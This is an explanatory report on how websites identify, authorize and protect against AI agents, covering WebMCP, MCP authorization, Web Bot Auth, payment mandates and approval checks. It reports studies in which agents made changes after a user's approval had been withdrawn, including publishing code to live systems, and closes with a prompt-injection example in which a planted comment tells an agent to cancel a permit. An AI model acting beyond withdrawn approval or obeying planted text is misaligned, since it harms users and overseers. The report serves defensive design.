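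Outside review began after the preview did. In May, the community group decided to ask the W3C's architecture, security and privacy reviewers for early comments, although it had no formal threat model yet (W3C minutes). In June it agreed to start the wider review and was already moving the draft towards a working group, which can produce W3C standards.

The architecture reviewers (the TAG) discussed WebMCP on 5 August. Farolino (2026), who works on the draft, reported that people kept asking why WebMCP gives agents a separate route into a site's code instead of making the page's own buttons and forms easier for them to understand. Some reviewers were happy with the separate route, but it gives the operator two routes to maintain and protect.

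Also in August, Shopify and OpenAI put WebMCP into their products. W3C Community Group notes contain an earlier warning that early adoption could make the design effectively permanent before outsiders could comment on it. These launches make that outcome more likely.

### When the reply gets lost

Suppose the agent calls `renew_permit`, the office files the renewal and charges the fee, and the connection breaks before the reply arrives. The agent can't tell this apart from a request that never reached the office. The permit may lapse if the request never arrived and the agent gives up, but the shopkeeper may pay twice if it did arrive and the agent tries again.

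Earlier versions of MCP let a client reconnect and collect the messages it had missed, but the July version removed this option. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the client must now send the call again as a new request with a new number, so the office can't use the number to match the two calls. If the connection breaks while the server is streaming its reply, the server must treat the break as a cancellation and should stop work as soon as practical. Stopping doesn't undo a renewal that the office has already filed.

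Without an idempotency key, the office receives two valid requests, files two renewals and charges two fees. With a key, the server stores `renewal-5f0c91` together with the renewal when it handles the first call. The second call has a new request number but the same key, so the server returns the first receipt without filing another renewal or charging another fee.

The key works only if the agent reuses it on a retry and changes it when the user wants another renewal. A language model that writes the call again may generate a new key, so it's safer for the client's ordinary code to create and store it. The server has to save the key and the renewal in a single step. If it saves the renewal and crashes before saving the key, the retry will file a second renewal. The server should also reject a key it has already saved if the inputs are different, and store keys for longer than agents are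 likely to keep retrying.

MCP leaves all this to the people who build servers and clients. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (May 2026) warns that the protocol doesn't directly enforce idempotency and that developers may overlook it. The protocol's July version has `idempotentHint`, which marks a call as safe to repeat. But if the office sets the hint and never stores the idempotency keys, a client that relies on the hint and repeats a call will file twice.

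Some tools are safe to repeat without a separate key. For example, sending Shopify's cart tool the same list twice leaves the same goods in the cart. If the office uses drafts, it can accept each `draft_id` for submission only once and return the original receipt after that. An agent can also check the permit's status before it retries, but this fails if the first call is still in progress.

A WebMCP tool can lose a reply in the same way. If the user is looking at the page and nothing seems to have changed, they may press the button while the agent is retrying. The page should therefore create one key when it opens the form and send it with both the tool call and the click, so the office treats them as the same renewal.

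## How does a website know which agent is calling, and for whom?

A website can usually tell which account a request belongs to, and sometimes whose software sent it. It can rarely tell which running copy of an agent is calling. None of the common methods shows by itself that the account belongs to a real person.

The permit office may want each of these facts for a different reason. If it knows whose software is calling, it can block a product that keeps filing bad forms. If it knows which running agent sent a request, it can stop that one without blocking thousands of others. It has to know which user the agent serves, because it will renew that user's permit and charge them the fee. For a petition or a public consultation, a site may also need to know that each user is a real person who hasn't already signed under another name.

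The table shows what each method establishes when it works as designed and nobody has stolen the credential.

| Method | Whose software? | Which running agent? | Which user? | A real and distinct person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's login session | No | No | The logged-in account | Only if the site checked at sign-up |
| A shared key | Only who received the key | No | The key's account, if it has one | No |
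| An OAuth access token | The registered client, with varying certainty | No | The account that granted access | Only if the site checked at sign-up |
| A signed HTTP request | The web address that publishes the key | Only if each agent has its own key | No | No |
| A separate credential for each agent | Not necessarily | The agent's account, but not which copy | The human account that owns it | Only if the site checked at sign-up |

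### The user's login session

When an agent works in the user's browser, its requests carry the same session identifier as the user's. The office can see which account is logged in but may not be able to tell whether the shopkeeper or the agent pressed the button. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, calls this impersonation and warns that it leaves gaps in accountability.

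The office can try to identify the agent from the request's User-Agent header, which names the browser, and from the network address the request comes from. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, explain why both clues are weak. Anyone can copy a User-Agent header, and an honest agent may present itself as an ordinary browser so that pages display properly. A network address often belongs to a cloud company that rents it to many customers, and it may still have a reputation earned by an earlier customer.

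With WebMCP, the office could write the tool's function so that it labels its requests as coming from an agent. An agent that clicks the button instead of using the tool would send no label.

### A shared key

An API key is a long secret string that the site gives to a caller, who sends it with each request. It is easy to set up, but anyone who has the key can use it. If a company runs ten agents on one key, the site can't tell them apart, so it can't block a faulty agent without blocking the other nine.

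According to figures cited in *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), 45.6 per cent of organisations run their agents on shared API keys and only 21.9 per cent treat agents as having independent identities.

Keys also work poorly on the open web. An agent that might visit any website would have to agree on a separate secret with each one and replace them all from time to time. Because the site also holds the secret, it could have produced the request itself, so the key is poor evidence in a dispute.

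### An OAuth access token

OAuth is a standard way for a user to let a program use an account without giving it the password. In MCP's version, an authorization server asks the user for permission and issues access tokens to the client. The office can run the authorization server itself or leave it to another organisation. MCP makes all this optional, but where a server uses it, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out these steps:

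1. The client calls the office's MCP server without a token. The server refuses with the status code 401 and sends the address of a document about itself. It should also name the scope the call needs, such as `permits:file`.
2. The document names the authorization server. The client fetches that server's own description, which includes its endpoints and its issuer, the web address that identifies it.
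3. The client identifies itself, preferably by giving a web address from which the authorization server can fetch a description of the client.
4. The client makes up a random secret and computes a hash of it, a fingerprint from which nobody can feasibly recover the secret. It opens the user's browser at the authorization server and passes on the hash, the scope and the address of the office's MCP server.
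5. The user logs in and approves. The authorization server sends the browser back to the client with a code, and should include its issuer.
6. The client checks the issuer, then sends the code and the secret to the authorization server. That server hashes the secret, compares the result with the hash from step 4 and returns an access token.
7. The client sends the token with every call. The MCP server checks that the token is valid, that the authorization server issued it for this particular MCP server, and that its scopes cover the call.

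Someone who intercepts the code can't exchange it for a token without the secret. The address in step 4 ties the token to one server, so a token for a library account won't work at the permit office. The office also can't forward a token it receives to another server, so if a renewal requires a lookup at the land registry, the office's server needs a separate token.

If an agent with a read-only token calls `renew_permit`, the server should return status code 403 and list every scope the renewal needs. The client can then ask the user for a new token that also covers filing.

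The office can tell from a token which account granted access. It can't identify the calling software as reliably, because that depends on how the client registered. An older method, which MCP has deprecated, let any program register itself, and South objects that this creates large numbers of anonymous clients. The newer method in step 3 connects the client to a domain name, but it works less well for desktop applications, which receive the code at an address on the user's computer. According to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), the client's published description can't by itself stop another program on that computer from posing as the client.

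Two copies of an agent that use the same token look the same to the office. A client can also obtain a token for itself, and then there may be no user to identify. An ordinary token works for anyone who holds it, which is why MCP recommends short lifetimes. In September, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) published final guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. Even a token used by the intended agent shows only that the user let the agent use the account, so the office needs other evidence that the user approved this particular renewal.

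### What MCP's issuer check fixes

An agent's client may connect to a permit office, a bank and a dozen shops, each with its own authorization server. If an attacker runs one of these servers, the client may send it a code or token that another server issued. This is a mix-up attack, and the Model Context Protocol's maintainers consider it more common when one client deals with many servers. The secret from step 4 doesn't prevent it, because the client would send the secret to the attacker's server along with the code.

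Lauber (2026) proposed a remedy in March, and the July version of MCP includes it. Before the client opens the browser, it records the issuer of the authorization server it has chosen. When the reply arrives, the client does one of the following:

| Does the server's description promise an issuer? | Does the reply contain one? | What the client must do |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Compare it with the recorded issuer |
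| Yes | No | Reject the reply |
| No | Yes | Compare it with the recorded issuer |
| No | No | Go ahead |

The two issuers must match character for character, so an extra slash at the end counts as a mismatch. If they don't match, the client must not display the reply's error message, because an attacker could have written it.

In the last row, the authorization server neither advertises nor sends an issuer, so the client has nothing to compare and the check gives no protection. According to its specification, a future version of Model Context Protocol is expected to require authorization servers to send an issuer. The check also fails if the client recorded a false issuer at the start.

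Another change ties a client's registration to the authorization server that issued it. In Model Context Protocol's example, a service moves to a new authorization server and the client has to register again there. A third change requires desktop clients to declare what kind of application they are, because some authorization servers had assumed that every client was a website and rejected the desktop ones.

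All these changes make the grant safer or more dependable. They make it more likely that the program holding a token is the one the user approved, but they don't give the office any new information about the agent.

### Requests signed with the provider's key

Web Bot Auth lets a company sign the requests its software sends, so that any site can check where they came from without arranging it with the company first. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, is developing it. Under Meunier and Major's draft, a signed renewal might look like this. The values are invented, and one long line is broken up for reading.

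```http
POST /renewals HTTP/1.1
Host: permits.example
Content-Digest: sha-256=:DIGEST-OF-BODY:
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://agents.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "@method" "@path"
    "content-digest" "signature-agent";key="sig1");
    created=1796428800;expires=1796429100;
    keyid="KEY-FINGERPRINT";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:SIGNATURE-VALUE:
```

`Signature-Agent` gives the web address where the provider publishes its public keys. `Signature-Input` lists the parts of the request that the signature covers and how long the signature is valid, here five minutes. The office fetches the keys from a fixed path at the provider's address, or uses a stored copy. It then checks the signature with the key that matches `keyid`.

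If the check succeeds, the office knows that someone holding a key published at that address signed the covered parts. Until the office has matched the key to the address, the address is only a claim. Even then, the signature doesn't show that the agent is harmless or that anyone authorized the request. Meunier and Major leave users and delegation out of the protocol. The protocol is meant for honest software that wants sites to recognise it, so it doesn't stop a provider with a bad reputation from moving to a new address.

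The example signature covers more than the draft requires. The minimum is the site's name and the `Signature-Agent` entry. A signature that covers only those two remains valid with any path, method or body sent to the same site until it expires, and Meunier and Major recommend an expiry of no more than 24 hours. The risk is small for a program that reads public pages but serious for filings, because someone who captured a signed status check could attach its signature to a renewal.

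To sign the body, the agent has to include a digest of it, as described above. Meunier and Major don't require a digest, because most automated traffic only fetches pages. A site that accepts filings should therefore require a signature that covers the method, the path and the digest. It also has to detect exact copies of a signed request, either by storing the signatures it has seen or by requiring a nonce, a random value that the site accepts only once.

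The protocol has no way to revoke a stolen key. The provider can remove the key from its list, but a site that stored the list will accept the key until it fetches a new copy. In the draft's example, a site may keep its copy for a day.

The draft has changed on two points that matter for write actions. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic Architecture* (Meunier, 2025) recommended that agents add a nonce to each signature and forbade keys tied to an individual person. The current version adds no nonce requirement of its own. It no longer bans personal keys, though it still warns that they expose their owners to tracking. In practice, a signature will usually identify a company or a product, and the office will need something else to identify the shopkeeper.

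An OAuth token could identify the account the agent is acting for. If the signature also covers the header that carries the token, the office can link the software to that account in a single request.

### Separate credentials for each agent

A site can also give each agent its own account, linked to a person's account. AgentsAccess' *Register an agent* documents such a system for a marketplace where agents sell services, post messages and transfer credits. A logged-in person can register up to ten agents. Each agent gets a public profile and a permanent API key, which the site shows only once.

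This identifies both the agent's account and the human account that owns it, so the site can suspend one agent without suspending its owner's other nine. But the key gives full access to the agent's account and doesn't expire, so anyone who copies it can act as that agent, and two copies of the agent can share it unnoticed.

AgentsAccess describes the owners as verified humans and forbids agents to register themselves. However, the registration request needs only the cookie of a logged-in browser session. An agent working in its owner's browser has that cookie, so it could probably register another agent. The limit of ten agents applies to each human account, so someone who opened a hundred accounts could register a thousand agents. The limit therefore depends on how well the sign-up check stops one person from opening many accounts.

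### A prototype that admits agents by nonce and keyed hash

Kim and Kim (2026) built a website with a login designed for agents, described in *Access Controlled Website Interaction for Agentic AI with Delegated Critical Tasks*. A separate server called Auth issues temporary keys.

The user asks Auth to delegate access to an agent and gives a trust level of high, medium or low. Auth creates a session key and sends the user only the key's identifier, which the user passes to the agent. The agent presents the identifier to Auth, which checks that the agent belongs to the right group and hands over the key only once. In the paper's example, the key gives two hours of access at high trust, one hour at medium and five minutes at low.

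To log in, the agent reads a random 32-digit nonce from the website and computes a keyed hash, known as an HMAC:

*response* = HMAC(*session key*, *nonce*)

The agent submits the response with the key's identifier. The website fetches the same session key from Auth, repeats the calculation and admits the agent if the results match. The agent never sends the key to the website, and an old response can't be reused because each login has a different nonce. Auth also tells the website the agent's trust group, which determines what the agent may see under the user's settings.

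The test agent ran on gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. It logged in every time with a correct key and never with a wrong one. A low-trust agent could read the user's email address but not the phone number. Auth rejected every agent from the wrong group and any second request for the same key, and the website ended every session on time.

Kim and Kim ran only five trials per condition, and a procedure that fails 30% of the time would still pass all five about one time in six. The checks are ordinary code and should behave the same way each time, so the main uncertainty is whether the model carries out its steps reliably. Kim and Kim simulated the purchase and ran the agent, the website and Auth on one machine. Successful runs took 127 to 140 seconds on average, without any network delay. Kim and Kim have not formally proved that the access rules always hold, and they leave that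 to future work.

The design lets a website connect an agent to the user who sent it, which Web Bot Auth does not. But the user, the agent and the website must all register with an Auth server they trust, which is easier within a company or a hospital than on the open web. The agent and the website also share the session key, so the website could compute a valid response itself. Web Bot Auth bans shared-secret signatures because they make it hard to prove who signed.

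### Do agents need identities of their own?

South argues for building on OAuth, treating an agent that calls a service as a client like any other and applying two decades of practice with clients. OAuth works well when the agent acts while its user is present and stays within one organisation's systems, or when a consumer connects an AI application to an existing account. It may be inadequate when agents work across organisations, continue long after the user has left, or serve several people with different permissions in one chat channel.

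South's main proposal is to replace impersonation with delegation, so that a service can see both the user and the agent. A token can already carry both names. One for the permit office might contain these fields:

```json
{
  "sub": "shopkeeper-4471",
  "act": { "sub": "https://agents.example/renewals" },
  "aud": "https://permits.example/mcp",
  "scope": "permits:file"
}
```

The first field identifies the user, `act` the agent acting for that user, and `aud` the server that may accept the token.

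Otsuka and colleagues think this isn't enough. They reviewed about 80 sources and concluded that identity for agents has to be designed from first principles. They point out that an agent can give different outputs for the same input, that anyone with a model's weights can run many copies of it, and that an agent may keep no memory from one task to the next. A credential that shows what an agent is therefore can't guarantee how it will behave.

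This argument sets a high standard for a credential. A passport doesn't predict what its holder will do either, but an office accepts one mainly to establish who is responsible for the application. Copying matters if a site needs to count agents or stop one of them, but much less if it needs to know whose permit to renew.

Otsuka and colleagues also assess existing standards less harshly than their conclusion suggests. They found that OAuth handles a single act of delegation well. They rated SPIFFE, a system that issues short-lived certificates to running programs, ready for production. SPIFFE can distinguish thousands of copies of the same agent, which none of the methods in the table does by default. It identifies the running program but doesn't guarantee what the program will do next.

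Their case is strongest for chains of agents. The shopkeeper's agent might pass the renewal to an accounting agent, which passes the form to a third. Each step should narrow what the next agent may do, and the office should be able to trace the request back to the shopkeeper. Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for checking such a chain, and South lists the same gap.

A token naming both the user and the agent would meet most of the office's needs when a single agent renews a permit through an API. Someone still has to decide what happens when the agent uses the shopkeeper's browser instead and presents no token of its own. South suggests that sites may close themselves off unless agents can be authenticated on the web.

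### Where the standards stand

No standards body has finished a standard that covers all four facts. The IETF's Web Bot Auth working group has adopted Meunier and Major's proposal, and the first working-group draft appeared in September 2026. The draft is meant to become a standard but expires in March 2027 unless the group renews or replaces it. A companion draft, *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), defines a card on which a signing agent can describe itself, with the same vocabulary that OAuth clients use to register. A broader IETF proposal on agent identity, AIMS, was still an individual submission with unfinished security sections when Otsuka and colleagues reviewed it in April.

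The W3C has hosted a community group on agent identity since April. According to the W3C's *Call for Participation in Agent Identity Registry Protocol Community Group* (2026), the group plans to develop credentials that link an agent to the organisation controlling it, and rules for revoking them. Five people supported the group's creation, and the W3C says that hosting it doesn't imply endorsement.

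NIST is at an earlier stage. In February its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, asked basic questions in a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). They included whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for a task, and how to issue, update and revoke its keys. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), a listing for a conference talk in November. Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), the second post in a NIST series on agent identity, followed in October.

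The NCCoE plans a project to demonstrate how organisations can identify and authorize agents. The project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "Super Intelligence"), still invites comments and describes the draft project plan as a future step.

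## How does a website know that the user approved this particular act?

Even with a valid login, a website can confirm that the user approved a particular act only if it has an approval naming that act and compares the approval with the request it is about to carry out.

Suppose the shopkeeper logs in and asks the agent to renew the permit for one year, and the agent misreads the form and requests three. The permit office sees the right account and a valid token with the scope `permits:file`, so it has no reason to refuse. If the shopkeeper had only asked when the permit expires, the same token would still have let the agent renew it.

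### A token for an hour or an approval for one filing

A token with that scope might let the agent file anything the office accepts for an hour. An approval for a single filing could look like this, with invented values:

```json
{
  "approval_id": "a-81f3",
  "action": "renew_permit",
  "form_hash": "HASH-OF-COMPLETED-FORM",
  "recipient": "https://permits.example",
  "fee": { "cents": 12000, "currency": "USD" },
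  "expires": "2026-12-05T10:15:00Z"
}
```

Before filing, the office hashes the form it received and compares the result with `form_hash`. It checks the recipient, the fee and the time, and marks the approval as used. To make sure nobody forged the approval, it either keeps its own copy or checks a signature.

| What happens after the user agrees | One-hour token for any filing | Approval for one filing |
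|---|---|---|
| The agent changes the term from one year to three | The office files for three years | The hash doesn't match, so the office refuses |
| The fee rises from $120 to $150 | The office charges $150 | The fee doesn't match, so the office must ask again |
| The agent submits the form twice | The office may file twice | The office refuses the second copy |
| The user has second thoughts | The agent can file until the token expires or the office cancels it | The agent can file until the approval expires, unless the office checks for withdrawals |
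| The shop's lease ends | The office files | The office files, unless the approval makes the lease a condition |

An approval that covers only one filing prevents the first three problems in the table. In the last two, the form is still the one the user approved, so comparing hashes doesn't help.

### One tool name, three readings

An approval also fails if the user and the site understand the act differently. *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP* (Huang, 2025), a set of slides from Microsoft, gives the example of a shopping site with a tool called `finalizeCart`. The name could mean "review the cart" or "complete the purchase". If the user wants to see the cart and the agent calls the tool to show it, the site charges the user's card.

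Huang asks who should answer for the mistake. One could blame the agent for guessing wrong, or expect the site to test its tool names with different agents and in different languages. This isn't really a security concern, according to the slides, and nobody in the example attacks anything. But the site's records would show an ordinary purchase from a logged-in account.

A prompt that asks the user to approve an act should describe the act's effect. "Allow finalizeCart?" may not help, because the user has to guess what the tool does, while "Pay $199 to Demo Shop" is much harder to misunderstand. The site is the best source for this description because its own code produces the effect.

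### Who asks the user?

The agent's application can prompt the user for approval, as ChatGPT does before a purchase. This works on any site, but the site may receive no sign that the user was prompted. If the question is sent through MCP, the site receives an answer, but not proof that a person gave it.

The application may also describe the act wrongly. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories about approvals in three agent products. The vendors have since fixed all of the flaws. In 12 of the advisories, the approval didn't cover what the product then did. One product, for example, showed the user a command but hid some of its arguments, so even a careful reader would have approved something they couldn't see. In the other five, the approval stayed in effect after a change that should have ended it, such as someone rewriting an approved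 script. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern one product, so although they show ways that approvals fail, they can't be used to estimate how often it happens.

The browser can also ask the user, for example when a site has marked a tool with `consequentialHint`. The WebMCP draft's `requestUserInteraction()` method would let a tool pause and ask the user a question. Nabors (2026), in *WebMCP connects the Web to AI Assistants and Agents*, points out that in September the draft named this method but didn't specify the steps a browser must follow when a page calls it. Browsers could therefore differ on who words the question, whether an agent may answer it, and what happens if the user closes the page. According to Chrome for Developers, how the user, agent and site should manage consent is still under discussion.

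A third option is for the site to ask the user on its own page. The permit office can show the completed form and the fee in its own words, then store the user's answer with the exact form. An agent working in the user's browser could also click the approval button, so for a serious filing the office might require something the agent can't supply, such as a fingerprint on the user's phone. The user then has to be available when the agent files.

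A signed statement of the user's instructions avoids that problem. The user approves the act or sets limits beforehand, and the agent then shows the site the signed statement.

### Do people read the prompts?

Studies of phones and browsers, done before today's agents existed, found that many people don't read prompts they see often. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 308 Android users and observed 25 more in a laboratory. In both groups, 17 per cent paid attention to the permissions an app requested at installation. Only 3 per cent of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant.

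Prompts can be effective, depending on their design and subject. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million browser warnings. Users clicked through about 70 per cent of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections but only a third of Firefox's, and through about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malware and phishing. A user whose agent asks for approval before each of 40 harmless steps has reason to expect that the next step is harmless too.

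For small acts, limits and undo periods may therefore protect people better than prompts. The shopkeeper could let the agent spend up to $50 a month at the permit office, receive a notice of each filing, and have a day to cancel before the office processes it. The limit caps the loss even if the shopkeeper never reads the notices, while the undo period helps only if they notice the mistake in time.

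AP2's *Implementation Considerations*, guidance for a payment protocol, recommends short-lived permissions, a way to manage the active ones, and notifications for agents that buy while the user is away. It gives no data on whether users are more attentive to notifications than to approval prompts.

Limits suit acts whose harm is mostly financial, not sworn declarations. An undo period doesn't help much with a public comment unless the site withholds the comment until the period ends. If sites prompt users only for acts like these, users will see fewer prompts and may be more likely to read them.

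### Payment mandates

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records such limits as signed data. Google introduced it in 2025 and released version 0.2 in April 2026. Work on a standard continues at the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines five roles. The shopping agent chooses and buys the goods. The merchant supplies them, and the merchant's payment processor handles the payment. The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, releases the means of payment. The trusted surface is the screen where the user sees and agrees to the terms, and it must not use a language model. The protocol treats the agent as a potential attacker, so ordinary code must perform every check.

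The user's permission takes the form of mandates, which are signed authorizations. A checkout mandate tells the merchant what the agent may buy. A payment mandate tells the credential provider and the payment processor how much the agent may pay, to whom and by what means. When the user is present, a purchase works like this:

1. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs a record of the checkout.
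2. The trusted surface shows the user the purchase and the payment. The user agrees and proves who they are, for example with a fingerprint.
3. The trusted surface signs both mandates. Each contains the same hash of the merchant's signed checkout.
4. The agent gives the payment mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and returns a payment token.
5. The agent gives the checkout mandate and the token to the merchant. The merchant compares the mandate with the current cart, and the processor checks that the payment belongs to that checkout.
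6. The merchant and the processor each return a signed receipt.

If the merchant raises the price after step 3, the new checkout has a different hash and the mandates no longer match it. Under the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), the checkout mandate also includes the merchant's signature, so the signature on the mandate covers the merchant's signature.

When the user will be away, they approve open mandates, which set limits. The agent later signs closed mandates, which describe one purchase. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes a worked example:

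| | Open mandates | Closed mandates |
|---|---|---|
| Goods | One pair of a named gold sneaker | That pair |
| Payee | Demo Merchant only | Demo Merchant |
| Amount | Up to $200 | $199 |
| Time | Valid for one hour | Created within 20 seconds |
| Whose key signs | The agent provider's | The agent's |

The merchant and the credential provider receive both kinds of mandate and check that the purchase stays within the limits. The open mandates name the agent's public key, so a thief who copies them can't use them without the matching private key. If the merchant isn't sure the purchase is within the limits, it can return an error that brings the user back to approve it directly.

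Other limits cover repeated purchases, such as one a month for a year within a total budget. To enforce a budget, the party checking the mandate has to add up all the earlier payments.

The last row of the table shows a weakness in the evidence. AP2 allows either the user's own credential or a trusted agent provider's key to sign the open mandates, and the example uses the provider's key. The merchant therefore relies on the provider's word that the user agreed. This may be enough for buying a pair of shoes, but it proves less than a signature from a key that only the user controls.

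AP2's documentation is also inconsistent about units. It defines the maximum payment in whole cents, and the worked example correctly gives $200 as `20000`, but the short example beside the definition gives `100.50`. The budget limit has no stated unit. Software that read cents as dollars would let the agent spend a hundred times what the user approved.

To prevent double spending, an agent must not present another open mandate until it has a receipt showing that the previous attempt failed. If that receipt is lost, the purchase stalls, which is safer than buying twice. But this rule relies on the agent, which the protocol doesn't trust. AP2 therefore suggests that ordinary code check each closed mandate before signing it with the agent's key.

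Even a correctly signed mandate may authorize something the user didn't want. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) listed 48 threats to version 0.2 and rated eight of them high-risk in at least one type of deployment. They found no complete public deployment to test, so they built their own and demonstrated all eight. The signatures protect the mandates from later changes but don't cover the catalogue entries, messages and tool results that led the agent to choose the goods. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) identifies the same gap in version 0.1, which used a different set of mandates.

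Ordinary card payments don't routinely carry information about what the user authorized, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). EMVCo, which manages the specifications for chip cards, is developing a way for the companies involved in a payment to see this information. It has released a draft framework for comment.

### When something changes after approval

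The shopkeeper may withdraw the approval, or the lease may end, while the agent is still preparing the form. Santos-Grueiro argues that a service should therefore check the approval at the moment it makes a change permanent. At that moment, a single approval has to meet up to five conditions, depending on the service's policy. For the permit renewal, they might be:

- The approval covers this filing, and the shopkeeper hasn't withdrawn it.
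- The facts behind it still hold, including the version of the form.
- Any earlier step, such as renewing the lease, is complete.
- The request matches what the shopkeeper approved.
- Nobody has cancelled the draft or closed the route the agent is using.

A single approval must meet all the conditions. Suppose the shopkeeper approves version 7 of the form, changes it to version 8, approves that too, and then withdraws the second approval. If the office's software checks separately whether any approval is still active and whether any approval matches the current version, both checks pass, because the first approval is still active and the withdrawn one matches version 8. The office then files version 8, which no active approval covers.

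Santos-Grueiro also tested whether agents notice when an approval stops being valid. Five models did 18 tasks on test services and were told to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the approval or one of its conditions changed. The agent got no signal, got a notice, or had a tool for checking the status. The table shows how many runs ended with an unauthorized change when the service itself didn't check. Each figure is out of 36 unless marked.

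| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

Fable has smaller totals because its provider's filters refused some of the requests.

Without a signal, the agent had no way to find out about the change in some runs. But even when its ordinary reading tools would have revealed the change, every model went ahead more than half the time. Notices worked very well for the three strongest models. In most of Qwen's failures with notices, it had sent the write before the notice could arrive. The status tool made a large difference only for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the other models used it after the change in at most half of their runs.

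Ordinary measures of success can miss the problem. In all 12 of their runs on three customer-service tasks from a standard benchmark, four of the models acted after the approval had ended. The benchmark's scorer gave every run full marks because it checked only the final state of the database.

A check on the server doesn't depend on the agent noticing that permission has been withdrawn. In a set of coding tasks, the three strongest models published code to a live system in all 12 runs where the owner had silently withdrawn permission and the server didn't check for permission. When the server did check, it blocked all 12 attempts, as it was built to do. In 11 of those runs, the agent then published to a separately approved test system, which its instructions allowed. In timing tests, Santos-Grueiro's checking software added less than a millisecond on average to a process that took about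 50 milliseconds.

The server has to check the approval and write the record in one indivisible step, because otherwise the approval could end between the two. This is difficult if another organisation holds the approval. In Santos-Grueiro's design, that organisation issues a single-use reservation with a short expiry time, and the server uses it up as it writes. If the user withdraws the approval once the reservation is issued, the server can still use the reservation until it expires.

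Strict checks also block legitimate work. One test sent 16 requests at a time, all relying on the same version of a record. The first to succeed changed the version, so the server had to refuse the other 15. A permit office that ties approval to the whole form would have to ask the user to approve it again after someone corrects a phone number. The office could avoid this by tying approval only to the fields that matter, but it would then have to choose those fields correctly.

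The agent may also change while a long-lasting approval is in force. An open mandate names the agent's key, and a developer can replace the model behind that key without changing the key. In *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) propose a ceiling on the agent's authority that only the user can set. Below that ceiling, the agent's authority can shrink freely after an update but can grow only on specified evidence. They prove that an update can't take the agent past the ceiling, provided that every protected action goes through a reliable monitor.

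### The same act by another route

The shopkeeper might approve a one-year renewal on the office's web page, and the agent might then send it through the API. If the request omits the term and the API assumes three years, the renewal will be for three years instead of the one the shopkeeper approved.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents*, propose a protocol for sites that an agent can use by more than one route, such as a web page and an API. The server converts each request into a standard description of its effect, with all default values filled in, and applies the same policy whichever route the request came by. It then issues a ticket that is valid only for that effect and that route. Before making the change, the server repeats the conversion and checks the current state again. If the agent gets a ticket through the web page and presents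 it to the API, the server cancels the ticket and the agent has to start again through the API. All tickets for the same request share an idempotency key, so only one can succeed.

To test the protocol, Zhu and Wang defined 12 kinds of action, such as deleting a document or granting access. An agent could perform each one through a graphical interface, a command line, an API, a script or MCP, which gave 60 routes. They ran 1,732 scenarios through two versions of the software, and all 3,464 resulting traces had the intended outcome.

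They also worked out how simpler protections would handle the same 1,732 scenarios. A guard on the graphical interface alone would get 576 right (33 per cent), and one policy shared by all the routes would get 1,440 right (83 per cent). Of the 292 that the shared policy would get wrong, 96 involved a switch of route and 96 a change before the write. In the other 100, the agent combined two permitted actions into a forbidden one by reading a confidential document and then sending its contents to an outsider.

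These percentages depend on the mix of scenarios Zhu and Wang chose. The perfect score shows that their software follows its own rules on cases they listed beforehand, not that it would catch a route they had overlooked. They have not released the code or tested the software inside a working agent product.

It's debatable whether every route needs its own ticket. Santos-Grueiro ties the approval to the exact effect and lets the service's policy determine whether the route matters. Zhu and Wang tie it to the route as well, because two requests with the same description may pass through code that handles them differently. A permit office could avoid much of this problem by having its web page, API and MCP server all call the same function to file a renewal. The function would compare the finished form, including any defaults, with the one the user approved.

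Zhu and Wang acknowledge that their protocol can't prove a person understood the request. If a shopper approved `finalizeCart` believing it would only show the cart, the purchase would still pass every check.

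## Can text that an agent reads make it submit something its user did not want?

Yes, a comment, an email or a tool's description can lead an agent to submit something its user never asked for. This is called prompt injection, and no developer has found a way to make a language model immune to it. Recent models resist most attempts, but attackers who can practise on their target still often succeed.

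Suppose the permit office lets the public comment on each shop's page, and a rival leaves a comment telling agents to cancel the shop's permit. The shopkeeper's agent opens the page to renew the permit and reads the comment. If the agent follows the instruction, the office receives a cancellation from the shopkeeper's account in a valid login session.

### Why models mix up data and instructions

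Ordinary software can keep data and instructions apart. When the office looks up a permit number, its program can send the command and the number to the database separately. The database then treats whatever somebody typed into the field as data, even if it is a command.

A language model receives instructions and web pages as one sequence of text. Developers mark where each part begins and train models to give the user's request more weight than a stranger's comment. But the marks are part of the same sequence, and the model has only learned a tendency to respond to them, which no other software enforces. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, trace the weakness to this mixing of trusted instructions with outside content.

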